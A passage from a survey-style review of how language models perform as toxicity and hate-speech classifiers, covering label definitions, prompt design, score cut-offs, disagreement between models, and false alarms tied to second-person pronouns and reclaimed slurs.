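| Learning from the Worst, Mistral-7B | 56.1 | 53.8 | 62.2 |
| Learning from the Worst, Flan-T5-XL | 61.0 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
| Measuring Hate Speech, Llama-3-8B | 75.9 | 74.2 | 74.7 |
| Measuring Hate Speech, Mistral-7B | 79.1 | 77.1 | 78.2 |
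| Measuring Hate Speech, Flan-T5-XL | 74.2 | 74.8 | 75.5 |

Using the collection's own definition beat using none in only four of the nine rows, three of them for Flan-T5. The better results in the last column overstate how well the assembled definitions work, because the best one was chosen after the test. Llama-3's high score on HateCheck without a definition may also be inflated, since Melis and colleagues suspect that the model had seen those sentences in training.

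Longer definitions don't reliably work better. In the first round of tests, Melis and colleagues spelled out the basic definition in increasing detail, and the longer versions tended to help Flan-T5 and hurt Mistral on all three collections. Mistral improved only in the second round, when they added new information, above all that hate can be implicit and can work through irony, stereotypes or misinformation.

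Individual clauses had more visible effects. One says that attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions are not hate speech, so the message about vegans would probably not count. With this exception in the prompt, Mistral's error rate on harmless HateCheck sentences that resemble hate was 23.3%, compared with 34.8% without any definition. But its error rate on hateful sentences with unusual spelling rose from 20.8% to 29.2%. Llama-3's error rate on the harmless sentences was 60.0% with a basic definition and 53.9% with a version that included the exception, but only 47.6% with no definition.

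Llama-3 did worst on sentences that quote hate speech to condemn it, getting about 94% of them wrong on average. None of the 17 definitions mentions quotation, so an explicit exception for it might help, but nobody tested one here.

Definitions seem to help more when the label's name explains little. He and Brandt's models scored a macro-F1 of 0.457 with the category names alone and 0.633 with fuller guidance that included examples and rules for hard cases as well as clearer definitions. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), definitions raised Llama-3.3-70B's F1 from 0.59 to 0.70 on texts about political violence in Pakistan, where the categories depend partly on who attacked whom. On texts about US protests, which have plain category names such as "rally" and "march", F1 slipped from 0.66 to 0.65. "Toxic" and "hate speech" are common terms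 that appear many times in a model's training data, so a short definition probably adds little.

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave newer models shorter and longer versions of the social network Bluesky's policy. The shortest described each label in a sentence or two, 242 words in all. Longer versions added the reasons behind the rules (1,574 words), detailed rules with exceptions (1,198 words), or both. The models were tested on 1,000 random posts, some with images. With the short version, they flagged far more posts than the human annotators, who found 2.7% unsafe. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the number of posts they flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%.

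With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 reached 0.52, and GPT-5.6 reached 0.41. Gemma and Qwen gave the same verdict on 95% to 96% of posts whichever version they received. The number of flags can still drop a lot, because nearly all posts are harmless and even a small change in verdicts can remove many false alarms.

However, these results may not carry over to toxicity. Bluesky's human moderators handle rudeness, intolerance and threats, but Bluesky doesn't publish the rules they use. Majumdar and colleagues therefore took the detailed rules from the company whose software automatically labels nudity, gore and self-harm on Bluesky. The gain from using detailed rules may come mostly from those categories. The random sample also contained only about 27 unsafe posts, too few to rank models with similar scores.

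### Whether models apply the definition they receive

A model can answer correctly from a label's name alone, so a correct answer doesn't show whether it used the definition. Mishra and colleagues distinguished the two cases by swapping definitions between names. For instance, a prompt might attach the description of a march to the label "rally". Given a text about a march, a model that applies the written definition will answer "rally", while one that goes by the name will answer "march".

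Mistral-7B's answers matched a label's usual meaning more often than the swapped definition. On the US protests, 56% matched the usual meaning and 11% the swapped definition. The figures were 30% and 3% on sentences from party platforms, which had 49 categories, and 21% and 13% on the violence in Pakistan, where most answers matched neither. Fine-tuning on human-labelled texts increased both Mistral-7B's and Llama-3.1-8B's agreement with the usual meanings by 5 to 29 percentage points, but barely increased their agreement with the swapped ones. The models followed the swapped definitions much more often when Mishra and colleagues also put labelled examples that agreed with those definitions into the prompt.

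This is a harsh test, because a person who read that "rally" means a march might also suspect a misprint and ignore the definition. Real platforms rarely contradict a word's usual meaning so openly, though many narrow it, for example by permitting insults that most people would call toxic.

*GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested that more realistic case. More than 20 models judged 2,000 texts under four sets of rules, each for a different setting. The rules for shopping reviews forbid all insults, while those for live chat at video game tournaments permit most insults and forbid only a few things, such as insults about gender and hatred of religious groups. GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 under the shopping rules and 0.51 under the gaming rules. Dong and colleagues suggest that models react to offensive-sounding words even where the rules permit them.

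The gaming rules forbid less, so violations are rarer, which alone lowers precision and explains part of that drop. The false-positive rate on permitted insults would be better evidence. The labels are also unusual because three language models assigned them, and human experts decided only where all three disagreed.

*LPG* (2026), which presents a model for checking messages against written policies, describes the same weakness in models that reason freely before they answer. These models tend to make only shallow use of the policy and judge by what they learned in safety training. Together with the results from swapping definitions, this suggests that a definition works best when it refines the meaning the model has already learned for a label. A rule that departs from the usual meaning needs to be tested separately, and labelled examples in the prompt may help the model apply it.

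### When the test labels follow another definition

The crowd labels for Li, Fan and colleagues' comments show how much a model's score can drop when its definition differs from the one behind the test labels. The crowd called 862 comments offensive and 803 toxic, including 622 that were both. If a model reproduced the "offensive" labels exactly and a researcher scored it against the "toxic" labels, its precision would be 72% (622 of 862), its recall 77% (622 of 803) and its F1 0.75. A model that reproduced the "hateful" labels exactly would have an F1 of 0.50 against the "toxic" labels.

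Melis and colleagues found that copying a collection's own definition into the prompt often doesn't raise the score, possibly because the collection's labels don't match that definition. *DefVerify* (2024) examined six well-known hate-speech collections and the classifiers that researchers had trained on them. For most collections, the classifier failed to recognise kinds of hate explicitly included in the written definition. Either the raters had not applied those parts of the definition or the collection held too few examples of them. Where the labels don't match the definition, a language model that follows the definition closely would score lower.

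Mismatched definitions don't explain every error, though. Yue and Vance also tested Claude Haiku 5.5 on collections from Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia that people had labelled for abuse, hate speech or personal attacks. Even when the question matched the collection's labels, Haiku flagged too many harmless comments that address someone as "you". A better definition of toxicity probably wouldn't fix that.

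Any public collection has this problem to some degree for a platform with its own rules. A good score on the collection shows that a model agrees with its raters, who never saw the platform's rules.

### When sensitivity is useful

A platform may want a detector to be sensitive to the label, because a game for ten-year-olds and a forum for political arguments need different rules. A detector that ignored the written rule could serve only one of them. When the rule changes, the verdicts should change only for messages that the new rule treats differently. If the new rule permits swearing, the model should stop flagging swearing and keep flagging threats. If somebody only rephrases the rule, the verdicts should stay the same.

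In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) asked two models whether to remove each of 500 tweets that people had labelled hateful (150), offensive (200) or neither (150). The models first judged the tweets without any rule, then under each of two rules. The permissive rule allowed removal only for explicit dehumanisation of protected groups, while the strict rule banned slurs and anything offensive or disrespectful.

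Barreto and colleagues count every changed verdict as a success for the new rule, whether the change is useful or harmful. The table separates the two, using their own verdict for each kind of tweet under each rule. The counts are calculated from their percentages.

| Rule and tweets | Correct verdict under the rule | Llama-3.1-8B changed | Mistral-7B changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive: hateful, removed at first | Remove | 34 of 146 | 82 of 149 |
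| Permissive: offensive, removed at first | Allow | 118 of 176 | 153 of 187 |
| Permissive: neither, removed at first | Allow | 38 of 51 | 69 of 78 |
| Strict: hateful, allowed at first | Remove | 3 of 4 | 0 of 1 |
| Strict: offensive, allowed at first | Remove | 21 of 24 | 13 of 13 |
| Strict: neither, allowed at first | Allow | 37 of 99 | 37 of 72 |

Under the permissive rule, most changes were useful. Llama let through two thirds of the offensive tweets it had first removed, but under a quarter of the hateful ones. Mistral was less selective and also let through more than half of the hateful tweets. The strict rule did worse with both models. Of the 61 tweets that Llama newly removed, 37 were neither hateful nor offensive, as were 37 of the 50 that Mistral newly removed. The rule had apparently made both models more likely to remove tweets of any kind.

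Some of these changes may be more defensible than they look. The strict rule ends with "When in doubt, remove", which encourages false alarms. Some tweets labelled hateful may contain a slur without dehumanising anyone, and the permissive rule would allow those. The starting instruction printed in the appendix also asks about a "health claim", even for the tweets. If the models received that wording, their first verdicts are a doubtful baseline.

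Harmful sensitivity is easier to recognise when only the wording of a rule changes. Melis and colleagues note that the Measuring Hate Speech collection's own definition contains the same building blocks as their basic one, in different words. Llama-3 scored 74.2% with one and 70.7% with the other. If a user saw a gap of that size between two different rules, they could not be sure that the difference in rules had caused it.

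### Models built to apply a written policy

Some developers train models to read a policy along with the message, and *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes one. Users can supply a policy as free text or a custom list of categories; otherwise, the model applies a default list. Its F1 ranged from 0.84 to 0.91 on custom policies about safety, finance, tax and attempts to manipulate a model, compared with 0.83 to 0.91 for a competitor, Granite Guardian 3.3. On another test, letting Nemotron reason before answering raised its F1 from 0.72 to 0.83 for one policy but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.73 for another.

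These scores come from the model's developers, and most of the policies have little to do with toxic comments. They also don't show what happens to a single message when the policy changes. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests this with images, where the correct verdict on the same image depends on the rule. Existing models often identified an image as risky but did not apply the changed rule. A small model did better after training on matched cases close to the boundary of a rule. Similar training might work for text.

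A model built for safety checks does not necessarily follow instructions well. Majumdar and colleagues tested Llama Guard, a version of Llama that Meta trained to detect a fixed set of harms. On the random Bluesky posts, its F1 was 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built on. Giving Llama Guard the full Bluesky policy did not close the gap.

Anyone who picks a moderation model also picks its categories and its definitions, if it has any. The categories may leave out things that a child would want to report. According to *Policy Over Purpose*, the model WildGuard has a category for toxic language and hate speech but doesn't define it. ShieldGemma, a similar model from Google, has a written hate-speech policy. It prohibits racial slurs and permits positive references to a protected group, so a friendly message that uses a reclaimed slur for the sender's own group fits both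 clauses.

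## Wording the prompt and setting the cut-off

Two people who use the same label and definition can still get different verdicts from the same model. One may ask for a yes or no, while the other asks for a rating, adds a few examples and tells the model to give its reasons. Each of these choices can change how many messages the model flags, but a user could predict whether the number will rise or fall for only a few of them.

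### Choices within the prompt

Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) tested several of these choices in *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*. They wrote 16 prompts covering every combination of options and had three models from 2023 label 3,480 comments on political news, from the collection that Li, Fan and colleagues used. The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, across all prompts with a given option.

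| Change to the prompt | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | Falcon-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instruction → version about half as long | 73.4 → 69.2 | 85.4 → 78.5 | 31.9 → 23.7 |
| One label → numerical scores | 74.0 → 68.6 | 85.1 → 78.8 | 17.7 → 37.7 |
| No reasons → reasons | 71.3 → 71.2 | 82.7 → 81.1 | 32.3 → 23.2 |

Atreja and colleagues count 17% of the comments as toxic, so a detector that flagged nothing would be right 83% of the time. GPT-3.5 scored below 83% with every option, and PaLM 2 scored above it with only two. Falcon's lowest score is about what it would get by flagging every comment. The changes in accuracy therefore probably come mostly from changes in how many comments each model flagged.

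Shortening the instruction lowered all three models' accuracy at detecting toxicity, but for judging the sentiment of film reviews, the short version worked as well as the long one or better.

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested whether rewording the prompt changes the main type of error a model makes. Some models err mainly by flagging harmless messages, others by missing harmful ones. After Hu paraphrased the instruction, the main type of error stayed the same in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test collection.

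Rewording a prompt can still change individual verdicts. In *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024) used software to paraphrase prompts and measured how well GPT-3.5's answers agreed across versions. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles Cohen's kappa but works for any number of labellers, and treated 0.8 as a rough threshold for good agreement. On seven of their twelve tasks, none of them about toxicity, agreement fell quickly below 0.8 or varied widely, even with fairly close paraphrases.

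The order of the answer options can matter more than the wording. When Hu switched which letter meant "flag" and which meant "do not flag", the main kind of error reversed in four of the 12 combinations, all involving two small models, Gemma-2-9B and OLMo-2-7B. These models apparently favour one letter whatever it stands for.

When Atreja and colleagues asked models for a probability for each label instead of just a label, accuracy fell for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 but rose for Falcon. The models had to make the probabilities add up to 1, which is harder than giving a single rating.

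Yue and Vance tried other answer formats with Claude Haiku 5.5. Toxicity rises as replies get deeper in a thread according to Haiku's labels, but falls slightly according to the raters' labels. Changing the format reduced this error, but most of it remained. The gap between the two trends was about 1.2 percentage points per level of replies with the usual four answer options, 1.1 with the scale reversed and 0.9 with a yes-or-no question.

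Asking models to give reasons has no consistent effect either. Falcon flagged 78% of the political comments when it didn't have to give reasons and 92% when it did, while GPT-3.5's accuracy barely changed. Kumar and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to their prompts for three Reddit communities, and GPT-3.5's accuracy changed by at most two percentage points. When Haiku reasoned at length before answering, its gap from the raters grew from 1.2 to 2.1 points per level.

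In Hu's test, by contrast, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason flagged 17% of harmless items as harmful, compared with 85% for the ordinary version. But it missed more harmful items, 21% compared with 8%. That training changed the model itself, so asking the ordinary version for reasons might not have the same effect.

When Yue and Vance put eight labelled examples, half of them toxic, before the question, Haiku's kappa with the raters rose from 0.25 to 0.27, but its gap from them grew by 0.3 points per level. Sixteen examples did not improve agreement further. A user who compared these prompts by kappa alone would have picked the one with eight examples and widened the gap.

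A prompt can also assign the model a persona. *Personas with Attitudes* (2024) uses two versions of a prompt that asks whether a post seems toxic, hateful or disrespectful "to you". The only difference is that one version has an extra clause telling the model to take on the perspective of a described person.

In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) tested 21 personas, each with a single trait such as an age, a religion or a political view. The models labelled 500 social media posts as normal, offensive or hateful. Most personas brought Mistral-Medium's labels closer to the human labels, all moved Qwen3-32B's further away, and GPT-OSS-120B's changed least. Agreement was lowest between personas with different political views. For Mistral, alpha between these personas was 0.57, compared with 0.83 to 0.89 for the other traits.

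All three models overestimated the severity of the posts, with or without a persona. The personas that agreed best with the human labels, including the right-wing and male personas, also overestimated it less. A persona may therefore improve agreement simply because the model flags fewer posts, much as it would with a higher cut-off.

Other persona studies give little reason to expect more. *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling* (2026) reports that with every method, some personas still did worse than others. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025), which used personality types as personas, almost all the models often disagreed with the human labels on more than 70% of the messages in one collection. This happened under most personas, which suggests the personas were not the main problem.

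Temperature is the only setting whose effect is easy to predict. If a model gives the answer "toxic" a probability of 20% for a message, it won't flag the message at temperature zero, where it always picks the more likely answer, but will flag it in about one run out of five at temperature one. A higher temperature makes verdicts less repeatable, and it adds flags if the model assigns most messages a toxicity probability below 50%. When Hu always took the most likely answer and repeated the test with three random seeds, the standard deviation of both error rates was at most 1.2 percentage points.

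### From answer to verdict

A program has to turn the model's answer into a verdict. It can read the answer letter, add up the probabilities of the toxic answers, or ask for a rating.

The simplest method is to read the letter in the model's answer. For most of their Claude labels, Yue and Vance took the first standalone capital A, B, C or D and flagged the comment if that letter was A ("very toxic") or B ("toxic").

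The probabilities a language model assigns to each possible letter before it writes one carry more information than the letter itself. Suppose it gives A 24%, B 28%, C ("hard to say") 8% and D ("not toxic") 40%. A program that reads only the letter would not flag the comment, because D is the most likely. A program that adds the probabilities of the two toxic answers, A and B, and flags any total above 50% would flag it, because they add up to 52%.

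Some commercial models, including GPT-5.4-mini in Hu's test, do not provide these probabilities. A user can instead ask the model how confident it is, but stated confidence was worse than the probabilities at separating likely errors from likely correct verdicts for all six general models that Hu compared.

Any model can be asked for a rating, but the rating may not match the model's own yes-or-no answer. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, asked four general models for both a hate score and a yes-or-no verdict. The score at which Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched from no to yes depended on the group under attack and was close to zero for some slurs, so no single cut-off would reproduce its verdicts.

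### Moving the cut-off

Probabilities and ratings both let the user choose the cut-off. In the invented example below, a model has scored ten messages from 0 to 100.

| Message | Score | Human label |
|---|---|---|
| "Get lost, you pathetic clown." | 96 | Toxic |
| "Nobody here can stand you. Leave." | 88 | Toxic |
| "What a load of bloody rubbish this update is." | 81 | Harmless |
| "Did you even read the post, genius?" | 67 | Toxic |
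| "You're wrong, and here is the link." | 58 | Harmless |
| "This damn puzzle took me three hours." | 45 | Harmless |
| "Oh look, the expert has arrived again." | 36 | Toxic |
| "I disagree with all of this." | 22 | Harmless |
| "You should try the new map." | 12 | Harmless |
| "Thanks, that fixed it!" | 2 | Harmless |

The next table flags every message that scores at or above the cut-off.

| Cut-off | Messages flagged | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
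|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 2 | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 60 | 4 | 75% | 17% | 75% |
| 50 | 5 | 75% | 33% | 60% |
| 30 | 7 | 100% | 50% | 57% |
| 10 | 9 | 100% | 83% | 44% |

Changing the cut-off doesn't change the scores, so the ranking is the same in every row. The toxic message has the higher score in 20 of the 24 possible pairs of one toxic and one harmless message. To catch the sarcastic remark about the expert, a moderator has to accept three false alarms, including the complaint about the puzzle. A better model or prompt might give the sarcastic remark a higher score.

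Rescaling the scores doesn't help either. Hu used one number per model to correct the models' overconfident probabilities, which shrank the gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6 but didn't change any verdicts or the ranking.

A model that answers yes or no applies a built-in cut-off. When a program reads the model's probabilities instead, the usual equivalent is a cut-off of 50%. In the invented example, a cut-off of 50 flags five messages, although the human raters called only four toxic. Raising the cut-off to 60 would flag four messages, the same number as the raters.

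The choice of cut-off can greatly change a model's results. Qwen2.5-7B flagged 57% of Yue and Vance's news comments at its own cut-off, and judging by its error rates, only about 12% of those flags were right. When the cut-off was set so that Qwen flagged as many comments as the raters did, about 28% of its flags were right, but recall fell from 92% to 28%, which shows that Qwen ranks these comments poorly.

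Matching the raters' flag rate of 7.6% requires fine-grained scores. Haiku's four answer options allow only three cut-offs, and none comes close to that rate. Flagging only "very toxic" marks 0.9% of the comments and finds 6% of the toxic ones. Including "toxic" raises the flag rate to 22%, and including "hard to say" would raise it further. When Yue and Vance instead asked for a rating from 0 to 100 and chose the cut-off with the best kappa on 500 labelled comments, Haiku flagged 8.2%.

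A matched flag rate makes models easier to compare, but it may not suit a platform that cares more about one kind of error. Hu weighs the two with a simple formula. If *p* is the share of toxic messages, *F* the false-positive rate, *R* recall, and a missed toxic message costs λ times as much as a false alarm, the average cost per message is

(1 − *p*)*F* + *p*λ(1 − *R*)

With Qwen's rates on the news comments, the matched cut-off is better if a miss is less than about nine times as bad as a false alarm. Above that, Qwen's own cut-off is better, even though it flags so many comments. A platform needs a random sample of its own messages, labelled by people, to estimate *p* or either error rate.

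### The same model asked twice

When Yue and Vance had Haiku label the same comments twice, 2.4% of the verdicts changed. Haiku flags only about 22% of comments, so if the changes ran equally in both directions, about one flag in twenty disappeared and as many new ones appeared on other comments. Such changes nearly cancel out in totals, and the trend with reply depth moved by only 0.02 points per level. They matter more to someone whose comment a platform would remove after one run but keep after another.

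Yue and Vance left the temperature at the provider's default. Kumar and colleagues set it to zero to make GPT-3.5's answers repeatable, but Barrie and colleagues explain why the answers may still vary. Graphics cards split a model's calculations into many parallel parts, and rounding can differ slightly from run to run. Some models also send the same text through different internal components. These differences can change how a message close to the cut-off is classified.

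Barrie and colleagues recommend running one prompt several times on the same sample and calculating alpha, then doing the same with paraphrases. If the repeated runs disagree, the prompt, the label or the model needs attention before the paraphrases are tested. The cause is sometimes trivial, as when GPT-3.5 sorted survey answers by political issue and agreement improved sharply once they removed answers in the wrong format. They estimate that a scaled-down check with GPT-3.5 costs between $3 and $150, depending on the sample size.

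### Different models given the same text

Switching models usually changes far more verdicts than repeating a run. In Hu's test, every general model received the same items and instruction. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10% of them but missed 54% of the harmful ones.

Fasching and Lelkes compared seven moderation systems on 1.3 million sentences built from templates, most of them hateful statements about one of 125 groups. The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective API to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. For 98 of the groups, the standard deviation of the seven systems' scores was above 0.2.

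Comparing scores alone can exaggerate or hide disagreement between systems, because they use different cut-offs. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the verdicts that OpenAI's moderation service flags sentences that score about 0.40 or higher, while Mistral's flags those that score about 0.63 or higher. If both services scored a sentence 0.5, only OpenAI's would flag it, but both would flag a sentence that OpenAI's scored 0.45 and Mistral's scored 0.90.

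Some of the disagreement may also be over what counts as hate. Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the general models no definition. Sentences attacking "woke people" averaged 0.417 with OpenAI's service and 0.943 with Mistral's. Whether they are hate speech depends on whether the definition covers attacks on people for their political views.

Yue and Vance show that much of the disagreement between classifiers can come from the cut-off. At their usual cut-offs, two ready-made classifiers, Detoxify and IMSYPP, flagged 3.8% and 37.3% of the same news comments. Based on Detoxify's labels, toxicity was estimated to rise by 0.15 percentage points each time an article's comment section doubled in size, compared with 1.58 points based on IMSYPP's. When the cut-offs were set so that both classifiers flagged the same share of comments as the raters did, the estimates were 0.32 and 0.34, and the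 raters' own labels gave 0.32. The two classifiers still disagreed about many individual comments.

A model's behavior can change substantially between versions released under the same name. Kumar and colleagues gave identical prompts and comments to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. Median recall across the 95 Reddit communities fell from 63% to 40%, while median precision rose from 75% to 83%. A moderator who relied on the March figures would have started missing far more comments that should have been flagged, without having changed anything.

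Disagreement between models can help to pick out messages for a person to check. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) gave 13 models and three human coders 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The models disagreed most on the texts that also divided the humans. Clearer written rules raised agreement among the humans and between humans and models.

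Models can share an error, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that a verdict is right than it would be if their errors were independent. All seven language models that Yue and Vance tested more often flagged harmless comments that used "you" several times.

### Settings to fix and record

A user should fix the following settings before labelling begins and publish them with the results:

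- The exact version of the model, with its date. A name such as "GPT-3.5" is not enough.
- The complete prompt, including any persona, the examples in their order and the order of the answer options. *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) notes that even capitalisation and punctuation can affect accuracy.
- The temperature, the maximum length of the answer and whether the model reasons before it answers.
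- The treatment of long messages. Yue and Vance kept only the first 2,000 characters.
- The rule that turns an answer into a verdict, and what happens when the answer is unusable. Mistral Large often refused to score sentences with slurs in the test by Fasching and Lelkes, so a program that counts refusals as "not toxic" could let through some of the worst messages.
- The cut-off, the labelled messages used to choose it and the resulting flag rate. A separate set of messages should supply the final scores.
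- The share of verdicts that change when the user repeats the run, and the share that change under a few paraphrases of the prompt.

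## Errors that depend on who is speaking and how

Two detectors with the same overall scores can treat groups differently, as an earlier example showed, if one of them reacts to a feature that some groups use more often. Suppose that a share *s* of a group's harmless messages contains some feature, such as a pronoun or a dialect spelling. If the detector flags a share *F*₁ of the harmless messages with the feature and *F*₀ of those without it, the group's false-positive rate is

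*sF*₁ + (1 − *s*)*F*₀

In an invented example, two groups write equal numbers of harmless messages. A certain feature appears in 60% of the first group's messages and 20% of the second's. One detector is unaffected by the feature and flags 8% of each group's harmless messages. A second detector flags 14% of harmless messages with the feature and 4% of those without it. It also flags 8% of harmless messages overall, but 10% of the first group's and 6% of the second's.

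The gap between the groups equals the difference in how often they use the feature, multiplied by *F*₁ − *F*₀. This holds if the detector treats the feature the same way in both groups. The groups can also be parts of a conversation, such as opening comments and late replies.

### False alarms on "you"

Yue and Vance found that "you" is such a feature. They counted the second-person words ("you", "your", "yourself" and so on) in news comments that raters had called harmless, and compared how often different labellers flagged those comments.

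| Second-person words in a harmless comment | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Detoxify, crowd's flag rate | A single human rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.1% | 16.5% | 2.6% | 5.9% |
| Four or more | 50.9% | 51.5% | 8.4% | 10.0% |

Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" instead of "you". Comment length doesn't explain the pattern, which appeared in all five length bands.

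To test whether the word "you" itself causes the flags, Yue and Vance replaced every second-person word with a third-person one in 24,116 comments and had the Claude models label them again. Haiku's false-positive rate on harmless comments fell by 4.8 percentage points where they replaced one word and by 13.0 points where they replaced three. Replacing pronouns by rule can produce odd sentences, so they also had Sonnet paraphrase some harmless replies, once keeping "you" and once using the third person. Haiku flagged 26.7% of the paraphrases with "you" and 18.1% of those in the third person. When they instead changed "they" to "you" in harmless replies that had contained no "you", Haiku's flag rate rose from 9.8% to 14.6%.

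Some of these comments may be ruder than their labels suggest. For example, no rater called "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" toxic, and Haiku stopped flagging it after the edit. An insult addressed to someone is also more likely to drive that person away than the same insult about somebody else, so it can be reasonable to change the verdict. However, Haiku's false-positive rate also rose from 8.3% to 42.9% among comments that no rater had called toxic or marked as an insult, a threat or anything similar. It seems unlikely that the raters overlooked that much rudeness.

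The other language models have the same weakness. At the crowd's flag rate, all seven models flagged harmless comments with at least four such words more often than harmless comments with none. The ratio of the two rates ranged from 3.3 for Qwen and Granite to 5.1 for Haiku, and from 1.0 to 3.2 for the fine-tuned classifiers.

The size of the effect depends on the setting. On Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia, where the question matched each collection's labels, Haiku flagged harmless comments containing "you" 2.9 to 7.8 percentage points more often than harmless comments without it. On the news comments, the difference was 16.9 points. In conversations between people and chatbots, where most harmless turns address the other party, a second-person word did not raise Haiku's false-positive rate.

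### How the errors create a false trend

Replies often address the person they answer, especially deep in a thread. Among harmless news comments, 23% of those that start a thread contain a second-person word, compared with 61% of those six or more replies down. With Haiku's difference of 16.9 points, the formula above predicts that the false-positive rate rises by about (0.61 − 0.23) × 16.9 ≈ 6.4 points between these two groups. Yue and Vance measured a rise of 1.02 points per level, or about 6 points over six levels.

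This explains why toxicity rises by 0.93 percentage points per level of reply depth according to Haiku's labels but falls by 0.12 points according to the raters' labels. A researcher who relied on Haiku would conclude that arguments escalate as they go on. When Yue and Vance compared only comments with the same number of second-person words, Haiku's error in the trend disappeared. Rewriting the pronouns removed 67% of the error for Haiku and 73% for Sonnet.

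They also drew samples of 10,000 to 100,000 comments and asked whether toxicity rose, fell or showed no significant trend. Haiku's labels led to a different answer from the raters' in 70% to 100% of the samples. In most of these cases, Haiku's labels showed a significant rise where the raters' labels showed no significant trend.

Flagging fewer comments helps but does not solve the problem. When the models rated comments from 0 to 100 and flagged the same share as the crowd, the error in the trend shrank to 0.39 points per level for Haiku and 0.49 for Sonnet, and ranged from −0.07 to 0.26 for the five open models. Telling Haiku in the prompt that addressing someone is not in itself toxic increased the error by 0.26 points.

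Haiku's error among replies grew from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level when Yue and Vance showed it the comment being answered, even though that comment might have helped it tell an ordinary reply from an attack. Sonnet's error hardly changed, and Qwen, which had shown almost none, began to show one.

The pronoun explains less of the error in this case. In replies where either comment contained "you", rewriting both comments removed only 25% of Haiku's error. Where both comments addressed someone, Haiku flagged 36% of harmless first-level replies and 50% of those at level five or deeper. After the rewriting, these rates were still 30% and 41%, so other signs of a back-and-forth argument probably also led Haiku to flag harmless replies.

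Other conversation statistics change as well:

- **Thread length.** Each time a thread doubles in length, its toxic share rises by 0.15 points according to the raters and by 1.93 according to Haiku. Part of this difference comes from Haiku's high flag rate. If the raters' votes are used to flag as many comments as Haiku does, the rise is 0.71 points.
- **Toxic replies.** Replies to toxic comments are 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as replies to harmless ones according to the raters, but only 1.80 times according to Haiku. Here the high flag rate explains why Haiku's figure is lower.
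- **Comparisons between sites.** The raters' labels clearly show which of two news sites is more toxic in 74 pairs. Haiku's labels reverse the order in 16 of them.

### Why high agreement does not rule out a false trend

Yue and Vance divide the error in a trend into parts. If a detector's mistakes are unrelated to reply depth, they only flatten the trend, multiplying the true one by *R* − *F*, the detector's recall minus its false-positive rate. Haiku's *R* − *F* is about 0.46, so if its mistakes were all of this kind, it would have reported a fall of about 0.06 points per level. The remaining parts measure whether false alarms and correct flags become more or less common with depth. The change in false alarms accounts for 90% of Haiku's error.

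This also explains why the usual correction for known error rates fails here. The correction divides the reported trend by *R* − *F*, which would be right if the errors were spread evenly. For Haiku, it increases a false rise of 0.93 points to 2.02 points.

Because kappa depends only on the totals, a detector with a very high kappa can still produce a false trend. Suppose a detector flags as many of the 1.25 million news comments as the raters did and reaches a kappa of 0.9, far above any model in the test. It would make about 8,800 false alarms and miss as many toxic comments. If the false alarms were all deep in threads and the misses all near the top, toxicity would appear to rise steeply with depth. Yue and Vance calculate that the trend measured with such a detector could be anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65.

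These are worst cases, and real detectors rarely come close to them. In six of the seven sets of comments Yue and Vance analysed, detectors with a higher kappa tended to have smaller errors in the depth trend. No detector with a kappa of at least 0.6 reversed the direction of a trend or made one look significant when it was not. But all the language models scored far below 0.6 on the news comments, and in that range kappa predicted the errors poorly. At the crowd's flag rate, Sonnet and Haiku agreed best with the raters but had the largest errors in the trend.

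### Reclaimed slurs

Whether a sentence containing a reclaimed slur is toxic can depend on who says it. Members of the targeted group may use the slur for themselves with pride or affection, as many people do with "queer", but the same sentence from an outsider may be an attack.

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, tested how older models handle slurs whose harm depends on who is speaking. They made 109 templates by replacing the slur with a blank in tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles, then filled each blank with eight different slurs in turn. Six transgender or non-binary annotators rated the resulting texts, with two annotators per text. They called 15.5% of the texts harmful if the author belonged to the targeted group and 82.4% if the author did not.

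All five systems tested (Perspective API, Detoxify, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral) flagged many texts that were harmless when written by a member of the group. Without information about the author, GPT-3.5 found 97% of the harmful texts, but only 18% of its flags were right. These figures imply that it flagged roughly 80% of the harmless texts.

The researchers then told the three language models that the author belonged to the group. In a third version, they also added four examples with explanations. The table shows F1 for texts by group members.

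| Model | No information about the author | Told that the author is a member | Told this and given examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Llama 2 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Mistral | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

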